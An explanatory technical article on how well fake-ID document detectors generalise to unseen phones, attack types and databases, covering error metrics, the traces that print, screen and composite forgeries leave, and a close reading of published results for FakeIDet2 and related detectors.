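# How well fake-ID detectors work on cameras, attack types and databases they were not trained on

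## What does a fake-ID detector do, and what does it mean for it to generalise?

A fake-ID detector is a program that examines a photograph of an identity document and estimates whether the document in front of the camera was genuine. Banks, payment firms and public agencies use these detectors when someone opens an account from home. The detector is one part of identity proofing, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) as the procedure in which an applicant gives a service provider evidence of who they are. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, divide a remote check into three subsystems. One validates the document, another compares a selfie with the portrait on the document, and the third checks the selfie for masks, printed photographs and similar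 tricks.

Research on the document part is still new. For *Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection*, Ruiz, Tapia and colleagues (2025) searched the literature from January 2020 to July 2025 and found only 29 primary studies that met their criteria, 13 of them about datasets. Commercial products have trouble too. In a 2025 US government test, only one of seven systems met the target for false acceptances, and a different one met the goal for false rejections, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

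Most current detectors are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. Those photographs were taken with particular phones and show documents from particular countries, and the fakes in them were printed on particular printers or shown on particular displays. A detector generalises if its error rates stay about the same on photographs that differ from the training data in these respects. Researchers use the term "domain shift" for the difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on.

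### From photograph to decision

The customer photographs the card with a phone. Software then finds the card in the picture, straightens it, crops out the background and scales the result to a fixed size. Tapia, Damer and colleagues (2024), in *First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card*, scaled every card to 384 by 384 pixels for their own baseline detectors, while one of the competing companies used 224 by 224. Some of the evidence of forgery is fine texture, and Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, warn that resizing and recompression can alter it. Muñoz-Haro, Tolosana and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Detection of Fake Identity Documents*, instead cut the card into small squares of 64 or 128 pixels a side, analysed each square and used a further network to combine the results. They did this mainly for privacy,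 since a single square reveals little about the owner.

The network returns one number, for instance between 0 for "genuine" and 1 for "attack" (some papers reverse the scale). To turn this number into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. The system then rejects every document that scores above it, or passes it to a human reviewer. A lower threshold stops more fakes but also turns away more honest customers.

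### The fakes

A presentation attack puts a false or altered document in front of the camera. In a print attack, the document is a copy printed on anything from plain paper to a plastic card. In a screen attack, the camera photographs a document on a display. A composite attack starts from a genuine document and changes part of it, typically the portrait, name or date of birth, either physically or in an image editor. Composites pose a particular difficulty because most of the picture shows a genuine card. Definitions of composite attacks vary somewhat, and Ruiz and colleagues also include documents that a forger builds from scratch with editing software.

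Das and colleagues use "injection attack" for any attack in which the forger bypasses the camera and feeds a manipulated image into the system digitally, for example through an upload form or a hijacked camera stream. The dataset *FantasyID* (2025) contains examples. Its makers photographed invented cards, then altered faces and text in the image files. A detector that looks for traces of printing or a screen may find nothing in such a file. If the forger prints the edited card and photographs the print instead of submitting the file directly, the result is a composite presentation attack. Ruiz and colleagues use "injection" more narrowly, for invisible noise that an attacker adds to mislead the classifier. Tapia and colleagues left injection out of their competition.

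"Print attack" is a loose category. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), divides attack objects more finely into "species", each defined by a shared production method. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), a draft from an industry body, applies the same idea to documents. Two prints from different printers on different paper can therefore belong to different species. The standard's introduction warns against assuming that error rates for one set of attack objects hold for another, and notes that current materials alone would yield tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprints.

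### The genuine documents

A detector should accept documents that a government issued, but privacy law and caution keep pictures of them out of public collections. Researchers therefore make mock-up cards with invented names and artificial or borrowed faces, and use these as the "genuine" class.

The stand-ins for genuine IDs vary in quality. The Korean collection KID34K uses 82 plastic cards made for the dataset. DLC-2021, a set of 1,424 video clips, uses laminated mock-ups of documents from ten European and neighbouring countries as genuine samples and unlaminated paper copies as print attacks, which, as Ruiz and colleagues point out, makes detecting lamination a central part of the task. None of these cards carries a government's own inks, holograms or hidden security features. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues put "real" in quotation marks when describing such samples, and argue that those in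 DLC-2021 are actually good fakes. Their database, FakeIDet2-db, starts from 47 official Spanish identity cards, but the public version contains only scrambled squares with sensitive fields blacked out.

Companies and some research groups hold large private collections of official documents. More than 60% of the detection studies that Ruiz and colleagues reviewed relied on private data, which outsiders cannot check. Ruiz and colleagues describe a "Reality Gap" between models validated on those collections and models that researchers could assess only on small public collections.

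### Measuring the errors

The ISO/IEC standard covers biometric sensors, such as fingerprint readers and face cameras, but researchers who study ID documents have borrowed its measures. Its two basic error rates are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which is the share of attacks of one type, or "species", that the system wrongly classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which is the share of genuine presentations that it wrongly classifies as attacks. A high APCER is a security problem, while a high BPCER means that honest people cannot open an account.

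APCER is measured for one species of attack at a time because an overall figure can hide a species that always succeeds. ISO/IEC give the example of two systems that each face ten species of attack, with a hundred attempts per species. One system stops every attempt from nine species but none from the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. The other stops 85% of the attempts from each species. The first system has the better overall figure, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can defeat it every time. For the same reason, Ruiz and colleagues define the overall APCER as the worst value among the attack types. Many headline figures still pool the attacks. Tapia and colleagues, for example, chose the winner of their competition on pooled attacks and plotted the individual types separately.

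Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers also want figures that do not require them to pick one by hand. The equal error rate and the BPCER10 family are not among the standard's defined terms, but they are common in the document literature, and Tapia and colleagues set them out as follows. The equal error rate, EER, is the error at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are the same. BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100 are the values of BPCER when the threshold holds APCER at 10%, 5% and 1%. (The 1% is an error rate and not a score: the threshold that produces it can lie anywhere on the scale.)

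In an invented example, a detector scores 1,000 genuine documents and 100 fakes, of which 50 are printed and 50 are displayed on screens. Higher scores mean "more likely an attack".

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents rejected, of 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Prints accepted, of 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Screens accepted, of 50 | 10 | 5 |
| BPCER | 2% | 10% |
| APCER for prints | 4% | 0% |
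| APCER for screens | 20% | 10% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector rejects few honest customers but lets through one screen attack in five. At 0.3, it lets through one in ten but rejects five times as many honest customers. For screens, APCER and BPCER are both 10% at 0.3, so the EER and BPCER10 are also 10%. If the tester pooled all 100 fakes, APCER would be 12% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.3, and the EER would be between 5% and 10%. Because prints are easier to detect, these pooled rates would understate the error on screens.

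The sample is also too small to set APCER for screens at 1%, because one accepted screen out of 50 is already 2%. BPCER100 for that type therefore has no real meaning.

The mix of documents in the test does not affect the error rates, but it does affect how many honest customers the system rejects for each fake it stops. *Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Document* (2024) reports that forged documents are far rarer than genuine ones in a real collection, and most of the forgeries for an industry test set had to be manufactured. Suppose the same 100 fakes arrive among 100,000 genuine documents. At the threshold of 0.3, the system would stop 95 fakes and reject 10,000 honest customers.

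### Why the equal error rate flatters a detector

To compute an EER, the tester uses the scores and correct labels of the test data to adjust the threshold until the two error rates are equal. A bank cannot do this, because it has already set its threshold on other data and does not know which of the documents it will receive are fake.

Suppose the bank keeps the invented detector's threshold at 0.3, and a new phone's software smooths fine texture. This lowers every score by 0.2, for genuine documents and fakes alike, so the bank's threshold is now equivalent to 0.5 on the old scores. Ten of the 50 screen attacks get through instead of five. BPCER falls from 10% to 2%, so fewer honest customers complain and the bank has no obvious reason to investigate. A researcher who photographs the same documents with the new phone still finds an EER of 10%, because the calculation moves the threshold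 to 0.1. If the scores had risen by 0.2 instead, the EER would again be 10%, but the bank would turn away many more genuine customers.

The EER measures how well the scores separate fakes from genuine documents, but not whether the detector's existing threshold is still in the right place. BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100 have the same limitation when the tester chooses the threshold that gives the required APCER on the test data. A poor EER on a new phone or database means that no threshold would make both error rates low, because at any other threshold at least one of them is as high as the EER or higher. A good EER shows only what the detector could achieve if somebody reset its threshold using labelled examples from the new setting.

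Research on face attacks tends to be stricter, fixing the threshold before testing. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) chooses the threshold that balances the two errors on a separate development set, applies it unchanged to the test data and reports the average of APCER and BPCER. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) also fixes the threshold before testing. For documents, the EER is still often reported as the main result, and Muñoz-Haro and colleagues use it as their main indicator. They describe an exception, the 2025 DeepID challenge, whose organisers set the threshold at 0.5 for every entrant in the detection track.

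A detector with a preset threshold can reject far more genuine users than intended when conditions change, as a test of the selfie part of the remote check shows. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial products that detect attacks on the face camera, each set by its vendor to reject 1% of genuine users. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took selfies on three phones. In office light, seven of the nine products kept rejections below 3% on every phone, but in near-darkness only one did. One product that rejected almost nobody in office light rejected 66% of users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22 in near-darkness. These products check faces, not documents, and the experiment measured only how often they rejected genuine users. It therefore cannot show whether poor light only shifted the scores across a fixed threshold or left the products unable to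 tell a real face from a fake.

### What can be missing from training

Experiments on documents repeatedly test detectors on a device, an attack type or a database that was missing from the training data. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues test one detector in all three cases. In their leave-one-out test for devices, they train on pictures from every phone except one, then include that phone in the test. They do the same with print, screen and composite attacks. In a cross-database test, they train on their own collection and test on somebody else's.

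Leave-one-out tests make it easier to tell why a detector fails. The cards and the way of photographing them stay the same, so if errors rise, the phone or attack left out of training is probably the cause. The error on that phone or attack should be read separately, because the test data also include the phones and attacks the detector was trained on, and averaging over all of them understates the increase.

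Testing on a new database is much less specific, because several things change at once. In face research, *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) describes cross-dataset tests as a way to expose changes in sensor and lighting. Attacks also differ between face collections, but the genuine examples are always live faces. With documents, even what counts as genuine is not constant across collections, as a comparison of two of the collections already mentioned shows.

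| | FakeIDet2-db | DLC-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | iPhone 15, Xiaomi Mi 9T Pro, Redmi 9C NFC | iPhone XR, Samsung S10 |
| Document designs | Spanish identity cards | Identity cards and passports of ten countries |
| Fakes | Laminated prints, pictures on a laptop display, official cards with fields pasted over | Unlaminated colour and greyscale paper copies, pictures on LCD monitors |
| "Genuine" | Official documents | Laminated mock-ups |

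A detector trained on the database in the left column and tested on the one in the right faces new cameras, new designs, new ways of making fakes and a new meaning of "genuine" all at once, so we can't tell from a rise in error which of these caused it. The last two rows also conflict. FakeIDet2-db treats a laminated print as an attack, while DLC-2021 treats one as genuine, so a detector that has correctly learned to reject home-made cards will be marked wrong for doing so on DLC-2021. Some changes can make the test easier. A greyscale paper copy of a colour card is a crude fake, so a collection with many of them can be easy in that respect even if its cameras and documents are unfamiliar.

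## What traces does a forgery leave, and how does the camera change them?

Before a detector receives a picture, the document has passed through a lens, a sensor and the phone's software, and usually a reduction in size. Each step adds something to the picture and removes something else. Wei and Guo (2026), in *Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration*, write the camera's part as a formula, which in words is:

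photo = processing(sampling(geometry(scene))) + noise

Geometry is the phone's distance and angle, sampling is how the sensor divides the image into pixels, and processing is what the phone's software does before it saves the file. A genuine card goes through these steps once. A card shown on a display has often gone through them twice, with two different cameras, and a printed copy has gone through a scanner or camera, then a printer, then a phone.

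### Ink, paper and pasted edges

Governments print documents in ways that office equipment reproduces badly. The Council of the EU's *PRADO glossary* describes intaglio printing, which leaves raised ink, and laser engraving, which blackens the plastic inside a card. Many documents also have backgrounds of very fine lines and tiny text. According to *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019), a photocopy or scan usually turns such text into a dotted or solid line, or makes it barely legible. In *e-Counterfeit* (2017), Berenguel, Ramos Terrades and colleagues built a detector for Spanish identity cards that relies on this loss of background detail.

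A desktop printer has only a few inks, so it produces intermediate shades with patterns of small dots, called halftones. In *Domain Generalization for Document Authentication against Practical Recapturing Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that inkjet and laser printers produce different halftones, and that office paper and glossy photo paper differ too. Their copies of student cards also showed noise, blur and altered colours.

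Some authorities use inkjet or laser printers to put the holder's details on genuine documents, so dots alone do not prove a forgery. *Document Recapture Detection Based on a Unified Distortion Model of Halftone Cells* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures errors in the size and position of the dots. These errors occur in both originals and reprints, so the method tests whether their statistics fit an original. With unknown printers and unfamiliar content, it scored above 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The trained networks in the comparison scored below 0.77.

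Print traces can show which printer produced a document. *Source Printer Identification from Document Images Acquired using Smartphone* (2020) uses phone photographs to identify which of eighteen printers produced a text. A detector trained on fakes from one printer could therefore learn traces specific to that printer instead of traces common to all copies.

The composites that Muñoz-Haro and colleagues made can show, in close-up, a change of colour and texture where a printed cut-out meets the card. The team obtained 56,017 squares from 250 photographs of genuine cards but only 3,810 from 250 photographs of composites, apparently because only composite squares with altered content counted. Das and colleagues list wrong fonts, uneven spacing and breaks in the background or the image noise as traces of fields changed in an image editor.

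The contrast between a card and a cut-out pasted onto it should depend less on the phone than overall colour or sharpness does, because both went through the same lens and software. A digital edit loses some of this advantage if the forger prints the result and photographs it, because the new photograph adds noise to the whole image. Das and colleagues note that this second capture can either expose the edit or hide it.

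### The display's pixel grid

A display is a grid of pixels, each usually made of red, green and blue stripes, and a camera sensor is another grid. Where two fine, regular patterns overlap slightly out of step, a coarser pattern called moiré appears. *Moiré Photo Restoration Using Multiresolution Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) explains that this pattern can change greatly when the phone moves relative to the screen. According to *UniDemoiré* (2025), it also depends on the sensor's pixel density, the lens's focal length and the display's pixel layout. A detector therefore has no single moiré pattern to memorise.

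Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CMA*, modelled what happens along one row of a displayed document. In slightly simplified form, the value of photo pixel number *k* is

photo(*k*) = blurred display(*kT* − Δ)

where *T* is the width of a photo pixel as projected onto the display and Δ is the offset between the two grids. Because the grids almost never line up, a photo pixel at the edge of a black letter may cover the blue stripe of a bright display pixel but not its red or green ones. The result is a bluish fringe on one side of the letter and a reddish one on the other. These fringes can remain in pictures where blurring and shrinking have already removed the moiré. They are strongest where dark text meets a light background.

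Moiré can also appear in a photograph of a genuine card, because the card's fine lines can interfere with the camera's sensor. Wei and Guo study the same effect in cloth, where the weave causes the interference. The 2019 forensics survey describes security patterns designed to produce strong moiré when somebody copies the document.

The position of the pattern helps to separate these cases. A pattern caused by cloth stays within the textured areas, while one caused by a display typically covers the whole picture. *Screen recapture detection based on color-texture analysis of document boundary regions* (Kunina, Sher and Nikolaev, 2023) looks for moiré that crosses the border of the document, since the card's own printing cannot cause stripes on the table beside it. Cropping the picture exactly to the card removes this clue.

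### Lens, sensor and software

A copy contains blur from more than one capture, because no lens is perfectly sharp. Thongkamwitoon, Muammar and Dragotti (2015), in *An Image Recapture Detection Algorithm Based on Learning Dictionaries of Edge Profiles*, found that a monitor's limited resolution contributes most to the extra blur in photographs of screens. Their detector, trained on how brightness changes across edges, correctly identified over 99% of the screen photographs and 94% of the ordinary ones, although the screen photographs had no visible moiré. The pictures were of general scenes, not documents. They also describe blur as largely unique to the camera that took the picture, so the same edges carry information about both the forgery and the camera.

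The sensor then samples the image. To record a repeating pattern correctly, it needs more than two samples per repeat. With fewer, the pattern appears as a false, coarser one, an effect called aliasing. Most cameras make this worse by using a mosaic of colour filters, so each point on the sensor measures only red, green or blue. Thongkamwitoon and colleagues explain that red and blue are sampled at only half the sensor's rate in each direction.

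If a display has 10 pixels per millimetre and a simple sensor records 19 photo pixels per millimetre of display, red has only 9.5 samples per millimetre, slightly fewer than one for each display pixel. The difference, 10 − 9.5, is half a cycle per millimetre, so a false red stripe appears every 2 mm. Green has the full rate along the row and produces no such broad stripe, so the picture shows coloured bands. Lens blur would weaken the bands, and a small change in camera distance would alter their spacing.

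Next, the phone's software estimates the two missing colours at each point from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing. *Aliasing in Digital Cameras* shows that a poorly chosen filter at this stage blurs the picture. Noise reduction removes faint, fine grain, and can remove paper fibres and pale halftone dots along with it. Sharpening exaggerates edges and can put a halo around ordinary print. Exposure, white balance and tone adjustments shift the colours of the whole picture, as *Towards Efficient and Scale-Robust Ultra-High-Definition Image Demoireing* (2022) describes. *Two-Branch Multi-Scale Deep Neural Network for Generalized Document Recapture Attack Detection* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2022) relies on two signs of a copied document, distorted colour and the loss of fine detail. The phone's colour adjustments and noise reduction can also cause these.

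Two phones can save pictures with the same pixel dimensions and still differ in all these ways. The three phones that Muñoz-Haro and colleagues used all saved pictures of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, or about 12 megapixels. Two had 48-megapixel sensors, so their software combined about four sensor pixels into one. The third had a 13-megapixel sensor and a lens that let in less light.

### Compression and straightening

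JPEG compression saves space mainly by storing fine detail less precisely, which affects dots, fibres and weak moiré before it affects the card's layout. Straightening the image of a tilted card also alters detail, because the software calculates each new pixel from several old ones. Berenguel and colleagues counted these as two alterations of every image before analysis began, and they avoided a third by not resizing the regions they examined to a common size. They also discarded images below 400 pixels per inch and worked at 600, which they took as the minimum for detecting counterfeit intaglio print.

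### What shrinking does to a display grid

Many detectors then shrink the image of the whole card to a few hundred pixels. Suppose the display with 10 pixels per millimetre fills a view 100 mm wide, slightly more than the 85.6 mm width of a standard card. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide has 40 photo pixels per millimetre, or four for each display pixel, which is enough to record the brightness of the grid correctly. Software then reduces the photograph to a width of 224 pixels.

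The crudest way to shrink the photo keeps about one pixel in 18. The view is 1,000 display pixels wide and the small picture is 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring kept pixels are 1,000 / 224 = 4.464 display pixels apart. The display's grid repeats every whole pixel, so only the fraction matters, and each kept pixel lands 0.464 of a cycle further along the grid's pattern of bright and dark. The pattern therefore seems to repeat every 1 / 0.464 = 2.15 pixels of the small picture, which gives it 224 × 0.464 = 104 false stripes that exist neither on the display nor in the original photo.

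If the phone moves back until the view is 120 mm wide, each step covers 1,200 / 224 = 5.36 display pixels, and the number of stripes falls to 80. In general, the number of stripes is the difference between the number of display pixels across the view and the nearest multiple of 224.

| Width of view | Display pixels across it | False stripes | Spacing in the small picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 1,000 | 104 | 2.15 pixels |
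| 112 mm | 1,120 | 0 | none |
| 113 mm | 1,130 | 10 | 22.4 pixels |
| 120 mm | 1,200 | 80 | 2.8 pixels |

At 112 mm the stripes disappear, and at 113 mm ten broad bands appear. This calculation assumes a perfectly regular grid parallel to the sensor and ignores rounding to whole photo pixels. Background lines printed five to the millimetre on a genuine card would also produce false stripes, about 2 mm apart in the 100 mm view.

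Smoothing the photo before shrinking it prevents this. If the software averages each block of about 18 photo pixels, which spans four to five display pixels, the bright and dark parts nearly cancel. In the 100 mm example, a plain average leaves about 7% of the grid's contrast, and a better filter removes almost all of it. To create moiré for training data, Wei and Guo shrink the same picture with and without smoothing, enlarge both versions and subtract one from the other.

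Smoothing removes the true grid along with the false stripes. According to *Multi-Frame Super-Resolution Reconstruction with Applications to Medical Imaging* (2018), filtering in general suppresses aliasing but also loses real fine detail. Patterns that are already coarse survive, however. The 2 mm colour bands from the earlier example would keep most of their contrast, because they formed in the camera and are wide enough to remain visible in the small picture. A detector that receives smoothed, shrunken pictures may therefore catch a screen attack at one distance and have little evidence of it at another. Changing the resizing method between training and use could also remove stripes that the detector had learned to rely on.

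### Whole cards and small squares

The reduced 100 mm view has 57 pixels per inch, about a seventh of the minimum that Berenguel and colleagues accepted. Even a picture cropped tightly to the card and reduced to 384 pixels across, the size Tapia and colleagues chose for their baselines, has only 114 pixels per inch. Berenguel and colleagues' minimum was for an older method based on hand-designed texture measurements, so it doesn't necessarily apply to neural networks. But no network can recover halftone dots or paper fibres that are no longer in its input, which leaves it with colour, layout, larger edges and any coarse moiré.

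FakeIDet2, a detector by Muñoz-Haro and colleagues, avoids this loss by cutting the photo of the card into squares at full resolution. At 40 photo pixels per millimetre, a square 128 pixels wide covers 3.2 mm of card, which would be only about seven pixels wide in the reduced picture. Chen and colleagues (2021) also used patches and discarded those that showed mostly plain background. They kept scans and phone pictures apart during training so that they would not have to shrink the scans heavily. But one small square cannot show whether a stripe continues across the card or whether the fonts in two fields match.

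Full resolution also preserves the phone's sharpening, noise and demosaicing errors. Training pictures are labelled only "genuine" or "attack", and a network will use any difference between the two groups. If most of the fakes were photographed with a phone that sharpens strongly, the network will treat strong sharpening as evidence of forgery. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues balanced phones, distances and lighting across genuine cards and attacks to make such shortcuts less useful. Balancing stops the network from using the phone to identify fakes, but the network still learns the dots and stripes as those particular phones recorded them.

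The 2021 experiments by Chen and colleagues fit this account. The team made two collections of genuine and copied student cards, using different printers, scanners and phones for each. Nine standard networks each had an equal error rate of 0.01% when trained and tested on the same collection. When they were tested on the other collection, the rates ranged from 4.75% to 24.87%. One network, ResNet152, produced both extremes, depending on which collection it had trained on. The networks had clearly learned something specific to the equipment, but the printers and cameras both changed between collections, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the error came from each.

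## What happens when a phone is missing from training?

The student-card experiments changed printers, scanners and phones all at once. In a narrower test of their detector FakeIDet2, Muñoz-Haro and colleagues left one phone at a time out of training but kept the same kinds of fakes, printer and display. The equal error rate rose from 8.64% to 22.61% when they left out the iPhone, but hardly changed when they left out either of the two cheaper phones. The test was small, and parts of its design make these figures hard to interpret.

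### Forty-seven cards and three phones

FakeIDet2-db contains 47 official Spanish cards, which belong to 47 different people and cover three versions of the card's design. The team photographed each card with an iPhone 15, a mid-range Xiaomi Mi 9T Pro and a low-end Redmi 9C NFC. An adjustable stand held the phone 10, 12.5 or 15 cm above the card. The team used five lighting set-ups: a dark room with flash, a dim room with and without flash, and a bright room with and without flash. They took 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 photographs per card, or 2,115 in all.

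They then took 2,115 pictures of each type of attack. For prints and composites, they used the same phones, distances and lighting as before. For screen attacks, they displayed the genuine photographs on a laptop and photographed each one with a randomly chosen phone.

The team used 1,000 of these 8,460 pictures in the experiments: 250 genuine images and 250 of each attack type, balanced across phones, distances and lighting.

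### How FakeIDet2 reaches a score

FakeIDet2 enlarges each square cut from the photo to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through DINOv2, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on general images). DINOv2's weights stay fixed, and a small added layer, trained on squares from the cards, turns DINOv2's output into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers.

Training uses four classes: genuine, print, screen and composite. It pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart by at least a certain margin. The training objective, AdaFace, comes from face recognition and adapts the margin to an estimate of image quality. Because composite squares are scarce, Muñoz-Haro and colleagues also weight the classes:

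weight = (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × starting weight

The starting weight is larger for rarer classes, and λ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Composites therefore count for more at first, and all classes count equally by the end. With 128-pixel squares and fully visible cards, this schedule gave an EER of 2.01%, compared with 3.66% without weights and 6.31% with fixed weights.

The second stage combines the squares through attention, which compares each embedding with all the others to set how much each one contributes. This can make a pasted field stand out from the rest of the card. The team's earlier detector, FakeIDet, averaged the scores of the squares. Its EER on composites was 54.08%, slightly worse than guessing, because the many genuine squares outweighed the few altered ones. FakeIDet2 reduced this to 2.09%. The attention stage accepts at most 384 squares, which the team considered enough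 for a whole card. But by their counts a genuine card yields about 890 squares of 64 pixels on average, so some may have gone unused.

The phone tests used the 64-pixel squares. The training cards had parts of their sensitive fields blacked out, but the test cards were fully visible.

### The errors with each phone left out

The team used 80% of the cards for development and 20% for testing, so no person's card appeared in both. They also kept the oldest version of the Spanish card out of training. The test set always contained pictures from all three phones, including the one left out of training. The table gives the EER in percent.

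| Training data | Screen | Print | Composite | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without iPhone 15 | 22.12 | 30.98 | 30.63 | 22.61 |
| Without Xiaomi Mi 9T Pro | 3.96 | 1.94 | 14.24 | 8.30 |
| Without Redmi 9C NFC | 8.07 | 1.94 | 7.13 | 8.97 |
| All three phones | 5.01 | 4.89 | 16.29 | 8.64 |

When the iPhone was left out of training, errors rose on every type of attack, about sixfold on prints. The amount of training data can't explain why the iPhone mattered more than the other phones, since removing any one of them took away about a third of the pictures. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues suspect that the iPhone recorded finer traces of forgery, which the detector needed to see in training.

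Some errors fell when a phone was left out of training. Without the Redmi, for example, the error on composites was less than half what it was with all three phones. Low-quality pictures may have made training harder, but the test set is so small that the difference could also be due to chance.

### How much can 50 images per class show?

A fifth of the 250 images in each class would be 50 test images, from nine or ten people. The published error rates support this estimate. In a small test, the error rates for genuine and fake images are rarely equal at any threshold, so researchers commonly choose the threshold where they are closest and report their average. One error among 50 genuine images is 2.00% and one among 53 prints is 1.89%, which average to the 1.94% in the table. Most of the other results fit a test set of 50 genuine images, 53 prints, 48 composites and 50 screens.

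One misjudged image therefore changes BPCER, or APCER for one type of attack, by about two percentage points, and the averaged EER by about one. The pooled results of 8.30%, 8.64% and 8.97% are consistent with four errors among the 50 genuine images and 13, 14 and 15 errors, respectively, among the 151 attack images. If so, removing the Xiaomi and removing the Redmi each changed the number of misjudged attack images by one.

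Four errors among 50 images is 8%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 3% to 19%. For the attacks, the interval is 6% to 15% when training includes all three phones and about 17% to 30% when it leaves out the iPhone. These two intervals do not overlap, so the increase is probably not due only to which images happened to be chosen.

The intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if every image were independent. The test has about five genuine photographs of each card, and a card that is hard to judge in one photograph may be hard in the others too. If the correlation between errors on the same card were 0.3 (an assumed value), the 50 images would be as informative as about 23 independent ones, and the interval around 8% would run from 2% to 26%. Retraining the same network can also change its errors, but the table gives only one result for each combination of phones.

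Two of the pooled figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Without the Redmi, the pooled EER is 8.97%, but the highest EER for any single attack type is 8.07%. This would be impossible if the EERs were exact. At the threshold for the pooled EER, BPCER and the average APCER over all attacks are both 8.97%, so at least one attack type must have an APCER of 8.97% or more, and its own EER must be at least 8.97%. Approximation in a small test may explain the discrepancy.

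The pooled EER of 22.61% for training without the iPhone looks too low. According to the table, a threshold that rejects 22% of genuine images lets through about 22% of screens and at least 31% of prints and composites. That is about 28% of all attacks, so the true pooled EER is probably a few points higher. The increase in error on each attack type is better evidence of the iPhone's importance than the exact pooled value.

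### Seen and unseen phones in one test

Only about a third of the test images came from the phone missing from training, and the table does not give that phone's error separately. The overall EER could therefore conceal a much higher error on that phone. EERs do not average exactly, so the following estimates are rough. If the error on the two familiar phones stayed at 8.64%, the error on the iPhone would have to be about 51% to produce an overall 22.61%. Errors of 5% on the familiar phones and 15% on the Xiaomi would average to 8.3%, the overall EER that makes leaving out the Xiaomi look harmless. With about 17 images per class from each phone, one image would change a phone's error rate by six points.

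The mixture can also exaggerate the problem, because one threshold applies to all three phones. Suppose a detector separates genuine cards from fakes perfectly on each phone but gives every iPhone image a higher score, so that genuine iPhone images have the same distribution of scores as fakes from the other two phones. The two error rates are then equal when the threshold rejects two thirds of the genuine iPhone images and accepts one third of the other phones' fakes. Each error is 2/9 of its class, so the EER is 22%. With a separate threshold for the iPhone, the EER would be zero.

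A similar shift in scores could have caused part of the measured increase, and separate EERs for each phone would help show whether it did.

The blacked-out fields also complicate the comparison. When Muñoz-Haro and colleagues trained on fully visible cards from all three phones, the pooled EER fell from 8.64% to 3.99%, and the error on composites fell from 16.29% to 7.17%. Every row of the phone table has the same mismatch between training and test cards, so the mismatch alone cannot explain the effect of the iPhone. But leaving a phone out of training might affect a detector trained on complete cards more or less than it did here.

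Screen attacks may also have brought traces of the missing phone into the training data. A picture of a screen taken with the Redmi could show a photograph taken earlier with the iPhone. If the team sorted screen attacks only by the second camera, any such pictures stayed in the training data when the iPhone was excluded.

### Comparing a document with a reference

The 2021 study by Chen and colleagues involved more devices. Its first collection of student cards used four phones, three scanners and an inkjet printer, and contains 84 genuine images and 588 copies. The second used two other phones, two other scanners, a laser printer and a high-end inkjet printer, and contains 48 genuine images and 384 copies. These numbers fit twelve cards, photographed or scanned with every device and copied with every combination of devices, so a network trained on one collection and tested on the other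 probably meets the same cards on new equipment. This keeps the document's design from affecting the result, but the test does not include new cards.

As well as standard networks, the team tested a method that compares the questioned document with a reference, much as a human examiner would. During training, the network receives three images from the same type of card: a high-quality genuine reference, another genuine image and a copy. It extracts features from each, and a small second network learns to give each pair a similarity *S* between 0 and 1. The main part of the training loss for each set of three is

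loss = max(0, e^(−*S*(reference, genuine)) − e^(−*S*(reference, copy)) + margin)

With the team's settings, the margin is about 0.07. If the genuine image has a similarity of 0.9 to the reference and the copy has 0.2, the expression inside the brackets is negative, so the loss is zero. If the similarities are 0.60 and 0.55, the loss is about 0.05, and training pushes the two similarities further apart. To judge a new image, the method compares it with genuine and copied examples of the same type of card.

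This reduced the errors on new equipment considerably. The table gives EERs in percent for the three networks that the team tested both ways.

| Network | First to second collection: standard | First to second: with reference | Second to first collection: standard | Second to first: with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 14.40 | 3.40 | 8.32 | 1.50 |
| ResNeXt101 | 10.85 | 2.27 | 7.14 | 1.47 |
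| ResNet50 | 13.04 | 1.30 | 16.66 | 4.00 |

Most of the gain came from learning how to measure similarity. When the team used three-image training with an ordinary geometric distance instead of a learned measure, the EERs were 12.51% to 20.80%, no better overall than those of the standard networks. Training on random sets of three images, instead of sets matched by card type and resolution, raised the EER by more than 3.5 points on average.

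The samples are again small. ResNet50's best result, 1.30%, is consistent with one error among 48 genuine images and two among 384 copies. The 95% interval for one error in 48 extends to about 11%. The near-perfect results on equipment seen in training are even less certain, because Chen and colleagues kept only a tenth of each collection for that test, or about eight genuine images in one and five in the other.

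In further tests, the standard ResNet50 accepted many fakes printed on a new type of paper, even when it had trained on images from the same printer and camera. The team made 80 copies on glossy photo paper with devices from the second collection. At a threshold meant to reject 5% of genuine images, the standard network accepted 50% of these copies when it had trained on the same devices and 40% when it had trained on the other collection. With the reference method, ResNet50 accepted 2.50% and 3.75%, respectively.

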